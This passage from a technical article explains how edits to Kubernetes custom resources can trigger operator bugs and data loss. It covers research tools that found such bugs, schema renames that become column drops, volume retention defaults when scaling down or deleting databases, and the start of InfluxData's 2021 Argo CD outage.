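The user had requested a valid value, and Kafka was using it. The comparison caused the restarts, so neither the text diff nor a dry run of the edit would have shown them. Someone watching Kafka for a few minutes after the change would have seen the restarts.

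The same operator had a similar fault with environment variables. Kubernetes returned them in a different order from the one the operator had computed, so the operator treated the two lists as different and kept updating and restarting the StatefulSet. Gu attributes 16 failures in total to comparisons that treated equivalent states of a managed system or of Kubernetes objects as different.

A *liveness probe*, a regular check that tells Kubernetes whether to restart a container, can cause restarts too. In three cases, the database was only slow, but the probe timed out and Kubernetes restarted the container. The developers allowed the probes more time or made them use fewer resources. Gu regards these fixes as workarounds, because a slow enough database would still fail the check.

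### Testing operators by editing their resources

Developers could find many of these faults by making edits on a test cluster and checking the results, but few do so systematically. In *Acto* (2023), Gu, Sun and colleagues examined 50 open-source operators and found that only 17 had any end-to-end tests, which run the operator together with the system it manages. In four operators they studied more closely, these tests changed 1.27% to 2.15% of the properties users can set. Most tests also began with a newly created system, whereas a production database has usually been through many edits.

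The Acto tool generates the edits automatically. It treats an operation as a pair of a current state *S* and a declaration *D*, and checks whether the operator brings the system to a new state that satisfies *D*. Testing every pair would take far too long, so Acto changes each property at least once, chooses values based on the property's meaning, and starts each edit from the result of the last. For a replica count, for example, it scales up and then down, and also down and then up.

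Acto has to determine whether the result is correct without information about the application. One check compares the declaration with the objects that the operator created in Kubernetes. In a Redis operator, this check revealed that a setting meant to keep a minimum number of replicas running during maintenance had no effect.

The other main check applies the same declaration to a new system and to one already running with other settings. If *D* is complete, both should end up in the same state. Gu describes a bug this check exposed in the operator for Knative, a system for running applications on Kubernetes. A new installation with the network component Contour turned off had no Contour Pod, but if a user turned Contour on and then off again, the Pod kept running and handling traffic.

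Acto found 56 new bugs in eleven operators; developers confirmed 42 and fixed 30. In 32 cases, the operator stopped before reaching the desired state, and neither it nor the managed system reported an error. Another 14 bugs caused errors or crashes in the managed system or the operator. For example, a valid edit to the TiDB database turned on a log for copying data to other systems. The log needed an additional group of servers, which the operator had not created, so the database servers crashed when the operator restarted TiDB to load the setting.

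The last ten bugs concerned recovery, and they show why reverting a bad pull request may not work. Many operators wait for the managed system to become stable before they start a new operation, so that two operations do not interfere with each other. But a system broken by an edit may never become stable, and the operator then ignores the revert as well. CloudNativePG avoids this problem for failed major upgrades by treating the return to the old image as a special case.

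Acto also submitted edits that were well formed but harmful, such as a request for more storage than the cluster had. It found 630 properties through which such an edit could put the managed system into an error state. In more than 35% of these cases, restoring the previous declaration did not repair the system. Gu's failure study found a related problem in 22 of the 50 failures in the user interface, which involved properties that supported some changes but not others. One MongoDB operator, for instance, could make a database reachable from outside the cluster but could not undo this when the user turned the property off.

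### Database settings and injected faults

Acto works with any operator because it focuses on properties that correspond to ordinary Kubernetes resources. It does not deliberately test settings specific to one database, and it does not cause faults in the database. Gu built a second tool, OAT, to do both. OAT takes values for database settings from the developers' own tests and examples. Where these have none, it generates values with a language model, GPT-4o, and about 78% of those values were meaningful.

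OAT then makes an edit, disturbs the database, or does both at once. It can crash a container, delay network traffic or cut the connection between servers. Once the fault is over, it checks whether the operator completes the change. Gu also wrote two small programs for each database. One reads the settings the database is actually using, and the other sends requests throughout the test so that OAT can detect short interruptions.

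OAT found 86 new bugs in six operators, of which developers confirmed 53 and fixed 28. Five of the six operators came from the failure study, so their developers had already fixed many earlier failures. Regular checks of logs, crashes and Kubernetes objects would have missed 37 of the bugs. In 33 of those, the database's actual settings did not match the declared ones, and in the other four the database was briefly unavailable.

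One of the interruptions came from a rolling upgrade of MongoDB. The operator restarted the servers one at a time and was supposed to wait until each was ready. But it counted a server as ready once the server accepted a network connection, which MongoDB does while still starting. The operator could therefore stop the next server too early and leave the database without the majority of servers it needs. The outcome of an edit like CloudNativePG's change from 18.1 to 18.2 also depends on how well the operator checks that servers are ready.

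Changing some settings safely requires a procedure that their names do not suggest. MongoDB's `directoryperdb` determines whether each database has its own directory. To change it safely, an administrator has to back up the data, stop MongoDB, change the value, restart MongoDB and restore the backup. The operator only changed the value and restarted the server, and MongoDB crashed. A Cassandra operator had the same kind of bug with `num_tokens`, which affects how the database divides data among its servers. Cassandra's official documentation did not include the requirements for changing it on an existing cluster, and Gu found them only in blog posts and experience reports.

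OAT found 46 bugs in which an operator violated a rule for running its database. For 13 of them, no documentation described the rule, so an engineer could have read everything available before approving an edit that triggered one of these 13 bugs and still have had no reason to reject it. Documentation existed for the other 33, but it was sometimes vague or scattered.

Neither tool measures how likely users are to encounter these bugs. Acto and OAT deliberately search for unusual combinations, and OAT's total gives a bug in a rarely used parameter the same weight as one in a common upgrade. The totals still show that mature, popular operators contained many undiscovered faults that an edit could trigger.

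### An earlier study of 210 bugs

*An Empirical Study on Kubernetes Operator Bugs* (Xu, Gao and Wei, 2024) examines 210 bugs in 36 operators. Xu, Gao and Wei searched public issue trackers by keyword, found 3,049 candidates, and kept bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. Their study is not fully independent of Gu's, because it covers ten of Gu's 13 operators, including Zalando's.

Xu and colleagues attribute 60% of the bugs to operators that wrongly observed or analysed the state of the system, and 27% to errors in the actions that followed. Gu attributes most failures involving managed systems to broken rules and only 16.5% to misread states. The two studies use different categories, so these figures don't necessarily conflict. Xu and colleagues classify a bug by the stage of the operator's work at which it arose, while Gu classifies these failures by what went wrong between the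 operator and the managed system. For example, an operator that promotes a replica without checking its log could count as a faulty analysis in Xu's scheme and a violated condition in Gu's.

They also found that 54% of the bugs produced only silent failures, such as a system that never reached the declared state. Gu's sample contains a larger share of outages, but the 50.2% applies only to interaction failures and the 54% to all 210 bugs. Both studies used public issues that had been fixed, so they exclude silent failures that no user noticed.

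According to Xu and colleagues, a rehearsal could expose many of these bugs. Almost all of them needed at most three operations, two changed properties and two faults, and 86% occurred reliably when the same events were repeated in the same order. A team could therefore catch many failures by first applying an edit to a test copy with the same version, settings and history as the production database. The copy also needs realistic traffic, and someone has to check the running settings because an operator can report success even when a change has silently failed.

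Xu and colleagues judged that two automated tools, Acto and an earlier fault-injection tool called Sieve, could detect 55% of the 210 bugs. They based this on the tools' designs and did not run them on each bug. Their study predates OAT.

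## Database schemas as custom resources: a removed line drops a column

CloudNativePG's `Cluster` object describes database servers. Other operators manage the tables inside a database. Their custom resources describe its *schema*, which here means the tables, their columns and types, and any constraints on the values. The operator compares this description with the running database and generates SQL statements to make the database match.

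Two such operators are the Atlas Kubernetes Operator, built on the schema tool Atlas, and SchemaHero, an open-source project from the software company Replicated. An `AtlasSchema` object can contain ordinary SQL table definitions. A SchemaHero `Table` object lists one table's columns in YAML.

### A renamed column

Suppose a PostgreSQL table named `customers` has 50,000 rows, and an engineer wants a clearer name for its `phone` column:

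```diff
 kind: AtlasSchema
 spec:
   schema:
     sql: |
       create table customers (
         id int primary key,
         name text,
-        phone text
+        phone_number text
       );
```

In SchemaHero, the same edit changes the `name` of one entry in the column list. The operator reads the structure of the real table and finds the columns `id`, `name` and `phone`. The edited file lists `id`, `name` and `phone_number`. One column exists only in the database and another only in the file, so a comparison can produce the first of these statements, although the engineer meant the second:

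```sql
-- drops one column and adds another
ALTER TABLE "customers" DROP COLUMN "phone", ADD COLUMN "phone_number" text;

-- renames the column
ALTER TABLE "customers" RENAME COLUMN "phone" TO "phone_number";
```

The first statement deletes 50,000 phone numbers and leaves an empty column. It succeeds because the new column allows nulls. If the definition said `text not null` without a default value, PostgreSQL would refuse to add the column to a table that already has rows. Both changes are in one statement, so `phone` would not be dropped either.

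Both statements turn the old structure into the same new one, so comparing the structures is not enough to tell which statement the engineer wanted. The matching type suggests a rename, but the engineer might be discarding unreliable old numbers and starting a column for verified ones, in which case the drop would be correct. Terraform has the same problem with renamed blocks, and engineers can use its `moved` block to record the rename.

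Atlas' *Announcing v0.22* (2024) introduced a prompt for these cases. When a removed column might match an added one, the command-line tool asks the user whether it was a rename. That works only if someone is at the terminal. According to Atlas' *Declarative Schema Renames*, a run without a person to answer, such as one started by an AI agent, falls back to dropping and creating the column, and the data is lost. A later release therefore lets the author record the rename in the schema itself:

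```sql
  -- atlas:renamed_from phone
  phone_number text
```

Atlas then plans the rename. The record is in the text diff, but in SQL it looks like an ordinary comment, and a colleague who deletes it as clutter before the merge turns the rename into a drop. In HCL, Atlas's other schema format, the record is an attribute named `renamed_from`.

SchemaHero's *Modifying Columns* describes changes to types and constraints but no way to declare a rename. An engineer can avoid losing the column's data by rejecting the migration that SchemaHero generates and renaming the column by hand in the database. The table then matches the file, so the next comparison should find nothing to change.

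Even a correct rename can cause an outage. During a gradual deployment, some copies of the application still run the old code and ask for `phone`, which no longer exists. PlanetScale, a database company, recommends a slower route:

1. Add the new column.
2. Change the application to write to both columns.
3. Copy the old values into the new column.
4. Change the application to read from the new column.
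5. Stop writing to the old column.
6. Drop the old column.

The last step is an intended deletion, at a point when the application no longer uses the column.

### Costly changes that drop nothing

Suppose an `orders` table has 500 million rows, and an engineer decides that `quantity` doesn't need such a large number type:

```diff
       create table orders (
         id bigint primary key,
-        quantity bigint
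+        quantity integer
       );
```

The operator generates one short statement:

```sql
ALTER TABLE "orders" ALTER COLUMN "quantity" TYPE integer;
```

PostgreSQL stores the two types in different sizes, so it rewrites the whole table on disk and blocks reads and writes until it finishes. Nobody would notice the delay on a test table with a hundred rows. On a production table, an administrator can cancel the statement, although Atlas warns that a team can only wait once the table is blocked. By the time someone cancels it, the application has already been waiting, and the team still has to make the change. If any row has a quantity above 2,147,483,647, PostgreSQL rejects the statement and keeps the old type.

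Atlas' *Migration Analyzers* lists many other edits with similar costs, including these:

| Edit | Database | What the database does |
|---|---|---|
| Make a column unique | PostgreSQL | Blocks all access to the table while it builds an index |
| Forbid empty values in a column | PostgreSQL | Reads the whole table to check it |
| Add a foreign key, which requires each value to exist in another table | PostgreSQL | Reads the whole table and blocks writes |
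| Add a value in the middle of a column's list of allowed values | MySQL | Copies the table |

The MySQL case is especially hard to see in a text diff. MySQL has to copy the table if `paused` is inserted alphabetically into a list of order statuses, but not if it is added at the end.

The first two edits can also fail because of the stored data. For instance, a unique constraint on email addresses works on a developer's test data but fails in production if two customers share an address.

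### Checks, approvals and their defaults

By default, the Atlas operator applies whatever changes the new schema implies, including those that drop data, according to Atlas' quickstart guide. If a GitOps controller submits the edited `customers` schema, the operator can drop `phone` without anyone seeing the SQL. By contrast, the Atlas command-line tool requires approval before applying a schema unless the user adds `--auto-approve`, which Atlas' *Declarative Schema Migrations* advises against in production.

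SchemaHero waits for approval by default. Its developers added this step after earlier versions had required users to trust the generated statements, as Campbell (2020), in *SchemaHero 0.9 Released*, explains. SchemaHero now handles an edit in this order:

1. The operator compares the edited `Table` object with the real table.
2. It creates a `Migration` object that contains the SQL.
3. Someone displays the SQL with `kubectl schemahero describe migration`.
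4. That person approves or rejects it with another command. The operator runs the SQL only after approval.

The setting `immediateDeploy` removes the wait. The output in Creationline's 2024 walkthrough, *SchemaHeroでDBのschema migrationしてみた*, also includes a command to recalculate the migration against the current table, which is useful if someone has changed the table since the operator generated the SQL. For the renamed column, the approver would see that the SQL drops `phone`, which the reviewer could not see in the pull request's text diff.

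The Atlas operator has a similar approval step, but teams need a paid Atlas Pro account and have to turn it on with `policy.lint.review`. According to Atlas, `ERROR` makes the operator wait for approval if its analysis finds a serious problem, which by default means a destructive change. With `WARNING`, it waits if the analysis reports any problem, and with `ALWAYS`, it waits before every change.

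With `ERROR`, the operator would stop before dropping `phone` but would start rewriting the `orders` table without approval. `WARNING` would stop both changes. It would also stop a correctly declared rename, because Atlas reports that renames can break applications still using the old name.

When the operator stops, it leaves the database unchanged, sets the object's status to `ApprovalPending` and adds a link to the planned SQL. After someone approves the plan on Atlas's website, the operator applies it at the next reconciliation. Until then, the database doesn't match the merged file, and an application that expects `phone_number` will fail if it is deployed.

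A team can also approve the plan before the merge. In the workflow Atlas describes, reviewers read the generated plan in the pull request, and an automated step stores it as approved after the merge. The operator applies an approved plan without stopping for review, even with `ALWAYS`. Each plan covers only the change from one schema version to another, so approving a plan that drops `phone` cannot authorise a different deletion later.

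Atlas has two other safeguards that act earlier. One is a setting that makes Atlas leave drops out of its plans, which Atlas (2023) introduced together with the operator. With `drop_column: true` under `diff.skip`, the edit to `customers` adds `phone_number` and keeps `phone`, so no numbers are lost. However, the application will read an empty column until someone copies the numbers over.

The other is a *lint* check, an automated inspection of migration files that teams usually run on each pull request. It fails if the SQL drops a column or table. According to Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy*, Atlas also runs the statements on a temporary database, which lets it detect a drop inside a stored function. Atlas' *Verifying Migration Safety* says the lint command has required Atlas Pro since version 0.38.

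| Safeguard | Default | How a team changes it |
|---|---|---|
| SchemaHero waits for approval | On | `immediateDeploy` turns it off |
| The Atlas operator waits for approval | Off | `policy.lint.review` turns it on |
| Atlas leaves drops out of its plans | Off | `diff.skip` turns it on |
| Atlas lint fails on a drop | On when a team runs lint | `error = false` turns it off |
| Atlas lint fails on a table rewrite | Off, reports it only | `error = true` turns it on |

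Anyone who writes a migration file can suppress the lint check for a single statement with the comment `-- atlas:nolint destructive`. Setting `force = true` makes the check ignore that comment, and Atlas recommends this setting wherever an AI agent can open pull requests. An agent with write access to the policy file could still weaken the policy, but a reviewer would see that edit in the text diff.

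When a team needs to delete a column, Atlas suggests removing every use of it from the application, renaming the column with a prefix such as `deprecated_`, waiting hours or weeks, and then dropping it. The lint check can allow drops of columns with that prefix and reject all others.

### Reverting the commit

Suppose the operator has replaced `phone` with an empty `phone_number`, and someone notices an hour later. An engineer reverts the commit, so the file lists `phone` instead of `phone_number`, and the operator drops `phone_number` and adds `phone`. The table has its original structure again, but `phone` is empty, and the revert has also deleted any numbers that customers entered during that hour.

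The repository has only ever contained the column's name and type, not the phone numbers. Baseten's *Schema migration* warns users of its hosted PostgreSQL service that re-adding a deleted column with the same name and type does not restore its data. According to Atlas, the only way to recover the data is to restore a backup. To keep everything written since the backup, a team can restore the backup as a separate database and copy the old numbers into the live table by customer ID.

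Reverting a successful rename can also lose data. The commit that renamed `phone` to `phone_number` included the `renamed_from` comment, so reverting the commit removes the comment. The operator then finds a `phone_number` column in the database and a file that defines `phone` but has no rename comment, so it drops `phone_number` and the 50,000 numbers in it. To reverse the rename safely, the engineer has to add a new comment, `-- atlas:renamed_from phone_number`, to the restored line.

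### Writing the SQL by hand

The older method is to keep a numbered series of SQL files, called *versioned migrations*, which a tool runs in order. The Atlas operator supports these through another custom resource, `AtlasMigration`. The rename then appears in the pull request as a new file:

```diff
+-- 20261007120000.sql
+ALTER TABLE "customers" RENAME COLUMN "phone" TO "phone_number";
```

The reviewer reads the statement that the database will run, so a drop would be visible in the diff. The author can also choose a less disruptive statement, such as adding a constraint as `NOT VALID`, which postpones the check of existing rows to a later step. However, the reviewer still has to know that a statement that looks harmless can lock a large table.

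Many tools generate these files from an edited schema and can make the same mistake with a rename. Prisma, a database toolkit for application developers, by default writes a migration that creates the new column and drops the old one. Its documentation tells users to correct the file before running it in production. Users can at least see the wrong statement in the file before it reaches the database.

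If a revert removes a migration file that the database has already run, the Atlas operator stops with an error unless `protectedFlows.migrateDown.allow` is true. Even then, Atlas says that undoing a migration reverses only structural changes by default, so it cannot recover the contents of a dropped column. The operator has no dry-run mode, so users have to preview migrations with the command-line tool.

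Versioned migrations take more work to maintain. SchemaHero's *Core Concepts* contrasts three files that create a table and add two columns with a single file that lists all the columns. After several years, an engineer may have to read dozens of files to learn what a table looks like. A new installation has to run them all, which Replicated's *Introducing SchemaHero* calls slow and brittle for software that customers install themselves. The usual remedy is to merge the old files into one periodically, which Replicated considers tedious.

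If two engineers write migrations on separate branches, the second to merge may have planned theirs against a schema that no longer exists. Someone may also have changed the database by hand. According to Atlas, version 0.8 of its operator can check for such differences before it runs a versioned migration, and block the deployment if it finds any.

With a declarative schema, the file always shows the intended table, and the operator can bring any older database up to date, but the team has to declare every rename and assign someone to read the generated SQL. Approving an Atlas plan in the pull request lets the reviewer see both the new table and the statement that produces it, but it requires the paid account and another automated step. A small team with one database may find it simpler to write the rename by hand.

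## Scaling down or deleting a custom resource: what happens to the data

An engineer can also lose data by lowering a number. This edit removes two of the five servers of a PostgreSQL database that Zalando's operator manages:

```diff
 kind: postgresql
 metadata:
   name: demo-cluster
 spec:
-  numberOfInstances: 5
+  numberOfInstances: 3
```

The disks of the two servers may survive or not, depending on settings that are outside this file.

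### From the replica count to the disk

After the merge, the change passes through several objects:

1. The operator lowers `replicas` on the database's StatefulSet from 5 to 3.
2. The StatefulSet controller removes the highest-numbered Pods. It shuts down `demo-cluster-4` completely before it removes `demo-cluster-3`.
3. Each of these Pods has a persistent volume claim. The StatefulSet's `whenScaled` policy determines whether Kubernetes keeps the two claims or deletes them.
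4. Each claim is tied to a *persistent volume*, the Kubernetes object that represents a real disk. If Kubernetes deletes the claim, the volume's *reclaim policy* determines whether the volume and the cloud disk go as well.

With `whenScaled: Delete`, the controller makes each of the two Pods the owner of its claim before removing the Pod, and Kubernetes deletes the claim once the Pod has stopped. A machine failure does not cause the claim to be deleted. A separate policy, `whenDeleted`, applies when someone deletes the whole StatefulSet. Both policies default to `Retain`. The Kubernetes documentation still lists "scaling down never deletes volumes" as a limitation, but this is true only under that default.

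Deleting a claim under either policy is an ordinary deletion, so the volume's own reclaim policy still applies (Kubernetes, 2021). According to Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes*, a volume that the cluster creates on demand takes its reclaim policy from its storage class. That policy is `Delete` unless the administrator who created the class specified another.

| What Kubernetes may delete | Setting | Where a team sets it | Default |
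|---|---|---|---|
| The claims of the removed Pods | `whenScaled` | On the StatefulSet, here through the operator's configuration | `Retain` |
| The volumes and cloud disks | `reclaimPolicy` | On the storage class, or later on each volume | `Delete` |

By default, both disks survive because Kubernetes never deletes their claims. If someone has changed `whenScaled` to `Delete`, the default reclaim policy won't protect the disks once their claims are deleted.

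### The same edit on two clusters

Suppose a company runs this database on two Kubernetes clusters and has set the operator in both to delete claims on scale-down. One cluster runs on Catalyst Cloud, a cloud provider whose storage classes retain volumes by default, according to Catalyst Cloud's *Persistent volume retention*. The other runs on MicroShift, Red Hat's small Kubernetes distribution. Red Hat's *Lifecycle of a volume and claim* states that MicroShift always deletes volumes it created on demand.

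An engineer merges the edit from five to three for both clusters. On Catalyst Cloud, Kubernetes deletes the two claims but keeps the disks and their data. On MicroShift, it deletes the disks too. The text diffs are identical, and a dry run would show only the new number for either cluster.

The software version can also affect whether the data is deleted. Red Hat's *persistentVolumeClaimRetentionPolicy for StatefulSet in OpenShift Container Platform 4 not working* describes a customer who set `whenDeleted: Delete` on OpenShift versions before 4.14, deleted the StatefulSet and found the claims and volumes still there. A team that expects the same behavior after upgrading OpenShift could lose its volumes.

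An engineer can check the outcome before the merge, though not in the pull request. The command `kubectl get pv` lists each volume with its claim and its reclaim policy. If a volume says `Delete`, Kubernetes' *Change the Reclaim Policy of a PersistentVolume* gives a command to protect it:

```text
kubectl patch pv <volume-name> -p '{"spec":{"persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy":"Retain"}}'
```

Changing the storage class instead would not help, because each existing volume keeps the policy it received at creation.

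When the claim on a retained volume is deleted, Kubernetes marks the volume as released and will not give it to another claim, because the previous user's data is still on it. To reuse the volume, an administrator must remove its reference to the old claim and create a new claim that names the volume.

### When losing the disk is acceptable

Each PostgreSQL replica holds a copy of the whole database, so deleting two replicas' disks doesn't necessarily lose any data. *KEP-1847*, the Kubernetes proposal for the retention policies, describes a user who would choose `whenScaled: Delete` because they want to save money, rarely change the number of servers, and can wait for a new server to rebuild its data from the others.

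This reasoning holds only if the remaining servers have all the data. The StatefulSet controller removes Pods by number, regardless of their role in the database. If `demo-cluster-4` is the primary, another server has to take over, and with asynchronous replication that server may lack the latest writes.

Keeping the claims can also cause problems when the team later returns to five servers, because the new Pods attach to the old volumes, which may be months out of date. Zalando warns that the volumes may even contain an earlier major version of PostgreSQL if the team has upgraded since. In that case, or if the replica has too much to catch up on, Zalando suggests reinitialising the replica, which means discarding its old data and copying from a current server.

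### Removing a member that holds data nobody else has

In many systems the members hold different data. Kafka divides each stream of messages, called a topic, into *partitions*, and stores copies of each partition on some of its servers, called *brokers*. Suppose a cluster has brokers numbered 0 to 4, and a partition has two copies, on brokers 3 and 4. Reducing the number of brokers to three stops both of those brokers, so neither copy is available. If Kubernetes also deletes their disks, that partition's messages are lost.

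An operator therefore has to do more than lower the StatefulSet's replica count. A safe removal goes roughly in this order:

1. Check that the remaining members have room for the data.
2. Copy the data to them and wait until the copies are complete.
3. Remove the departing member from the system's own list of members.
4. Stop its Pod.
5. Delete its storage, if the team no longer wants it.

Confluent's Kafka-based platform at first did the steps for removing a broker in the wrong order. Version 6.0 shut the broker down before moving its partitions, so some partitions temporarily had too few copies. Customers could remove only one broker at a time and had to wait for the cluster to rebalance after each removal.

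The membership change in the third step matters for systems that decide by majority vote. Such a system counts the members on its own list, which Kubernetes does not update. With five registered members, a majority is three. If two Pods stop while all five members are still registered, one more crash halts the system. Once the list contains only the three remaining members, a majority is two, so the system can keep working after one crash.

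Two simultaneous membership changes could interfere with each other. Camunda's workflow software, which runs on a cluster of brokers, rejects a new configuration change while another is in progress. If an engineer merged two scaling edits in quick succession, the second would not be able to take effect until the first had finished.

### How Strimzi blocks a scale-down

Strimzi's Kafka operator used to remove brokers without checking whether they held partition replicas. The design proposal *Preventing scale-down of brokers containing partition replicas* notes that the documentation only told users to move the partitions first. Since version 0.38, the operator checks for replicas before removing a broker.

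Strimzi (2024) demonstrates the check on a cluster of four brokers, numbered 0 to 3, with one topic. The topic has three partitions, each with three copies:

| Partition | Brokers before the move | Brokers after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

When the user lowers `replicas` from 4 to 3 without first moving the partition copies off broker 3, the operator keeps all four brokers running, marks the Kafka object as not ready, and reports that broker 3 is not empty. Removing the broker would have left partitions 0 and 1 with one copy permanently offline. The example uses temporary storage, which is deleted with the Pod, so no retention policy could have kept broker 3's copies.

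To empty the broker, the user creates another object, which instructs Cruise Control, a tool for redistributing Kafka's data, to move the partitions:

```yaml
kind: KafkaRebalance
metadata:
  name: my-rebalance
  annotations:
    strimzi.io/rebalance-auto-approval: "true"
spec:
  mode: remove-brokers
  brokers:
  - 3
```

The move can take a long time if the partitions are large. A team using GitOps would merge this object first, wait for the move to finish, and then merge the lower replica count. The diff in the second pull request doesn't show whether the move has finished, but the operator checks this.

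In version 0.38, a blocked scale-down made the whole reconciliation fail, so an unrelated edit, such as a new Kafka setting, would also have had no effect until someone restored the old number of brokers. Red Hat's *Revert blocked scale-down and continue reconciliation* records a later fix, which reached version 2.7 of the company's Strimzi-based product. The operator now reverts only the scale-down and applies the other changes.

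The refused edit can still take effect later. According to Red Hat, the operator removes the brokers as soon as they are empty. If the lower broker count remains in the repository and, weeks later, a colleague empties broker 3 for some other reason, such as replacing its disk, the operator removes the broker. A team that no longer wants the scale-down should therefore revert the edit.

Red Hat also reports a possible timing problem. Because Strimzi updates the `KafkaRebalance` status only every two minutes, the operator can detect that the brokers are empty, remove them and restart Cruise Control while the status still shows the move in progress.

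Users can turn the check off with an annotation on the Kafka object:

```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    strimzi.io/skip-broker-scaledown-check: "true"
```

Strimzi provides this annotation for busy clusters, where new topics keep placing partitions on a broker that is nearly empty. Red Hat's *Scaling clusters by adding or removing brokers* warns that skipping the check is likely to make reconciliation fail if topics remain on the broker. The annotation stays in force after the scale-down, so a later edit from five brokers to three would also skip the check.

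The replica count may also be in a different object than in the 2024 example. In version 3.1 of its product, Red Hat puts it in a `KafkaNodePool`, which describes a group of brokers, instead of in the `Kafka` object.

### Deleting the whole resource

When someone deletes a custom resource, or a GitOps controller prunes it, the operator's code usually determines what happens to the storage. Operators for similar databases have opposite defaults. Altinity develops an operator for the analytics database ClickHouse, and Percona develops one for PostgreSQL. Aiven's operator manages databases that run on Aiven's own service, outside the Kubernetes cluster. Rook runs Ceph, which combines the disks of many machines into shared storage, and Rook's *Cleanup* describes how to remove it.

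| Operator | Default when someone deletes the resource | Setting that changes the default |
|---|---|---|
| Altinity | Deletes the claims | `reclaimPolicy: Retain` in the claim template |
| Zalando | Deletes the claims | `enable_persistent_volume_claim_deletion: false` in the operator's configuration |
| Percona | Keeps the claims | The finalizer `percona.com/delete-pvc` on the resource |
| Aiven | Deletes the managed service | The annotation `controllers.aiven.io/deletion-policy: Orphan` |
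| Rook | Leaves the data on the machines' disks | A confirmation phrase in the resource |

Altinity demonstrates its default by deleting a ClickHouse cluster with one server, after which both the claim and the volume are gone. The walkthrough uses version 0.20.3 of the operator, so a team with a newer release should repeat the test. The protective setting has the same name as the storage class's reclaim policy but applies to the claim, and it works only in one position:

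```yaml
volumeClaimTemplates:
- name: storage-vc-template
  reclaimPolicy: Retain        # the operator follows this line
  spec:
    # reclaimPolicy: Retain    # here the operator would ignore it
    accessModes:
    - ReadWriteOnce
```

A reviewer who sees `reclaimPolicy: Retain` among the added lines could easily miss that it is indented incorrectly. The operator labels each PersistentVolumeClaim it will keep, and Altinity advises users to check for that label on the running cluster.

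If the claims survive, reapplying the same file recovers the data. Altinity did this after deleting a protected cluster and found its test table intact, because the new Pods reused the old claims. In a GitOps repository, reverting the commit that removed the file would restore the database and its data.

Zalando's settings are easier to misread, because an administrator who has checked only the StatefulSet retention policy could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the data is safe. That policy, which also governs scale-down, has a `when_deleted` setting that defaults to `retain`. This protects the volumes if someone accidentally deletes the StatefulSet. But if someone deletes the `postgresql` resource above it, the operator deletes the claims regardless of the policy.

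The custom resource for Aerospike, a distributed database, has a `cascadeDelete` flag that determines whether the operator deletes the persistent volume claims. The storage class also affects whether the data survives. Aerospike's deletion instructions for version 3.3.1, from 2024, do not give the flag's default, so it is safer to set the value explicitly in the file.

Deleting a MongoDB resource could also destroy its backups. MongoDB listed a known issue in version 1.4 of its operator where deleting a resource with backups removed all existing snapshots "without warning". This happened because Ops Manager, MongoDB's management software, required users to terminate a deployment's backups before deleting the deployment. In the MongoDB feature request *Do not delete backups of deleted deployments*, a user reports testing this three times and losing the backups each time. In June 2020, a MongoDB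 user asked for snapshots to remain until their normal expiry date.

MongoDB later removed the warning from its list of known issues, in the same documentation change that added the backup setting `spec.backup.mode`. The removal is weak evidence that snapshots now survive, though the behaviour may have changed. A team can check by deleting a test deployment that has a snapshot. It should keep a copy of production backups where Ops Manager cannot delete them.

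### Confirmation written as a field

Rook requires an explicit statement before it erases anything from the machines' disks:

```diff
 kind: CephCluster
 spec:
+  cleanupPolicy:
+    confirmation: yes-really-destroy-data
```

Adding the phrase doesn't delete any data, and the team can remove it at any time before the `CephCluster` resource is deleted. If the phrase is still there when someone deletes the resource, Rook starts a job on each machine that removes Ceph's files and wipes the drives. Without the phrase, the data stays on the drives until someone erases it by hand.

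A reviewer can understand this diff without knowing Rook, unlike a change to a replica count or an encryption setting. With GitOps, the confirmation must also be merged separately, before the deletion. If one pull request both added the phrase and removed the file, the phrase would never reach the cluster, and Rook would delete the resource without wiping the drives.

This safeguard can fail if the team abandons the deletion but leaves the confirmation in the repository. A colleague who removes the resource by mistake months later would then wipe the drives without confirming anything. Rook reduces this risk by blocking all other configuration changes to the cluster while the phrase is present. Someone will probably notice when the next ordinary edit has no effect, but the phrase could remain for years in a cluster that nobody edits.

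Zalando's operator can instead require a confirmation that expires. The Postgres Operator's *Administrator Guide* describes two annotations, one for the current date and one for the database's name:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: demo-cluster
  annotations:
    delete-date: "2026-10-07"
    delete-clustername: "demo-cluster"
```

With both checks on, the operator will delete this database only on 7 October 2026, so annotations left in the file authorise nothing after that day. If someone copies the file to create another database and forgets to update the name, the annotation does not authorise deleting the new database. A template that fills in the name automatically would remove this protection. The date check can be inconvenient, because a pull request that waits overnight for review needs a new date.

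Both checks are off until an administrator chooses names for the annotations in the operator's configuration. Turning on `enable_owner_references` disables them again.

Even when the checks work, the API server still deletes the `postgresql` resource. The database keeps running, but the object that describes it is gone, and the reason is recorded only in the operator's log. According to the Postgres Operator guide, a user can safely recreate the resource. Its status first shows a failure and should change to running at the next synchronisation. The new resource has a new UID, which can trigger a rolling update of the Pods, so an accidental deletion may still cause a brief interruption even if the operator refused to delete the database.

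Percona's finalizer has no expiry and no such side effects. A team might add `percona.com/delete-pvc` to a test database so that its storage is deleted with it, then copy the file for production. When someone deletes the production resource two years later, that line allows the operator to delete the claims. If a team forgets about Altinity's `reclaimPolicy: Retain`, the worst result is a bill for unused disks. It therefore makes sense to keep protective settings permanently and to set an expiry date for any setting that permits data to be destroyed.

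## Mass deletions by controllers: InfluxDB Cloud and other incidents

The confirmations that Rook and Zalando offer each protect a single storage cluster or database. A controller that manages a whole Kubernetes cluster can delete far more after a single change. On 17 September 2021, engineers at InfluxData merged a pull request that added a service to a production cluster in Europe, which hosted InfluxDB Cloud, the company's online database for timestamped measurements. Argo CD then deleted most of what was already running on the cluster.

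### Two Applications with one name

In Argo CD, an Application is an object that specifies a directory of files and the cluster to apply them to. InfluxData kept its Applications in the repository too, so Argo CD also managed their definitions. Argo CD's users call this arrangement *app of apps* because a parent Application creates and updates child Applications.

The pull request added a child Application for a service that would collect data on IOx, InfluxData's new storage engine. InfluxData's *EU-Central-1 is down*, the company's report from three days after the outage, gives the intended name and the one in the pull request:

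```text
ApplicationName: 'iox-cd-aws-prod01-eu-central-1',    # intended
ApplicationName: 'idpe-cd-aws-prod01-eu-central-1',   # merged
```

An Application named `idpe-cd-aws-prod01-eu-central-1` already existed and contained most of InfluxDB Cloud's services. The report says developers mistyped the name, but a later article, InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)*, attributes the mistake to an error in automation.

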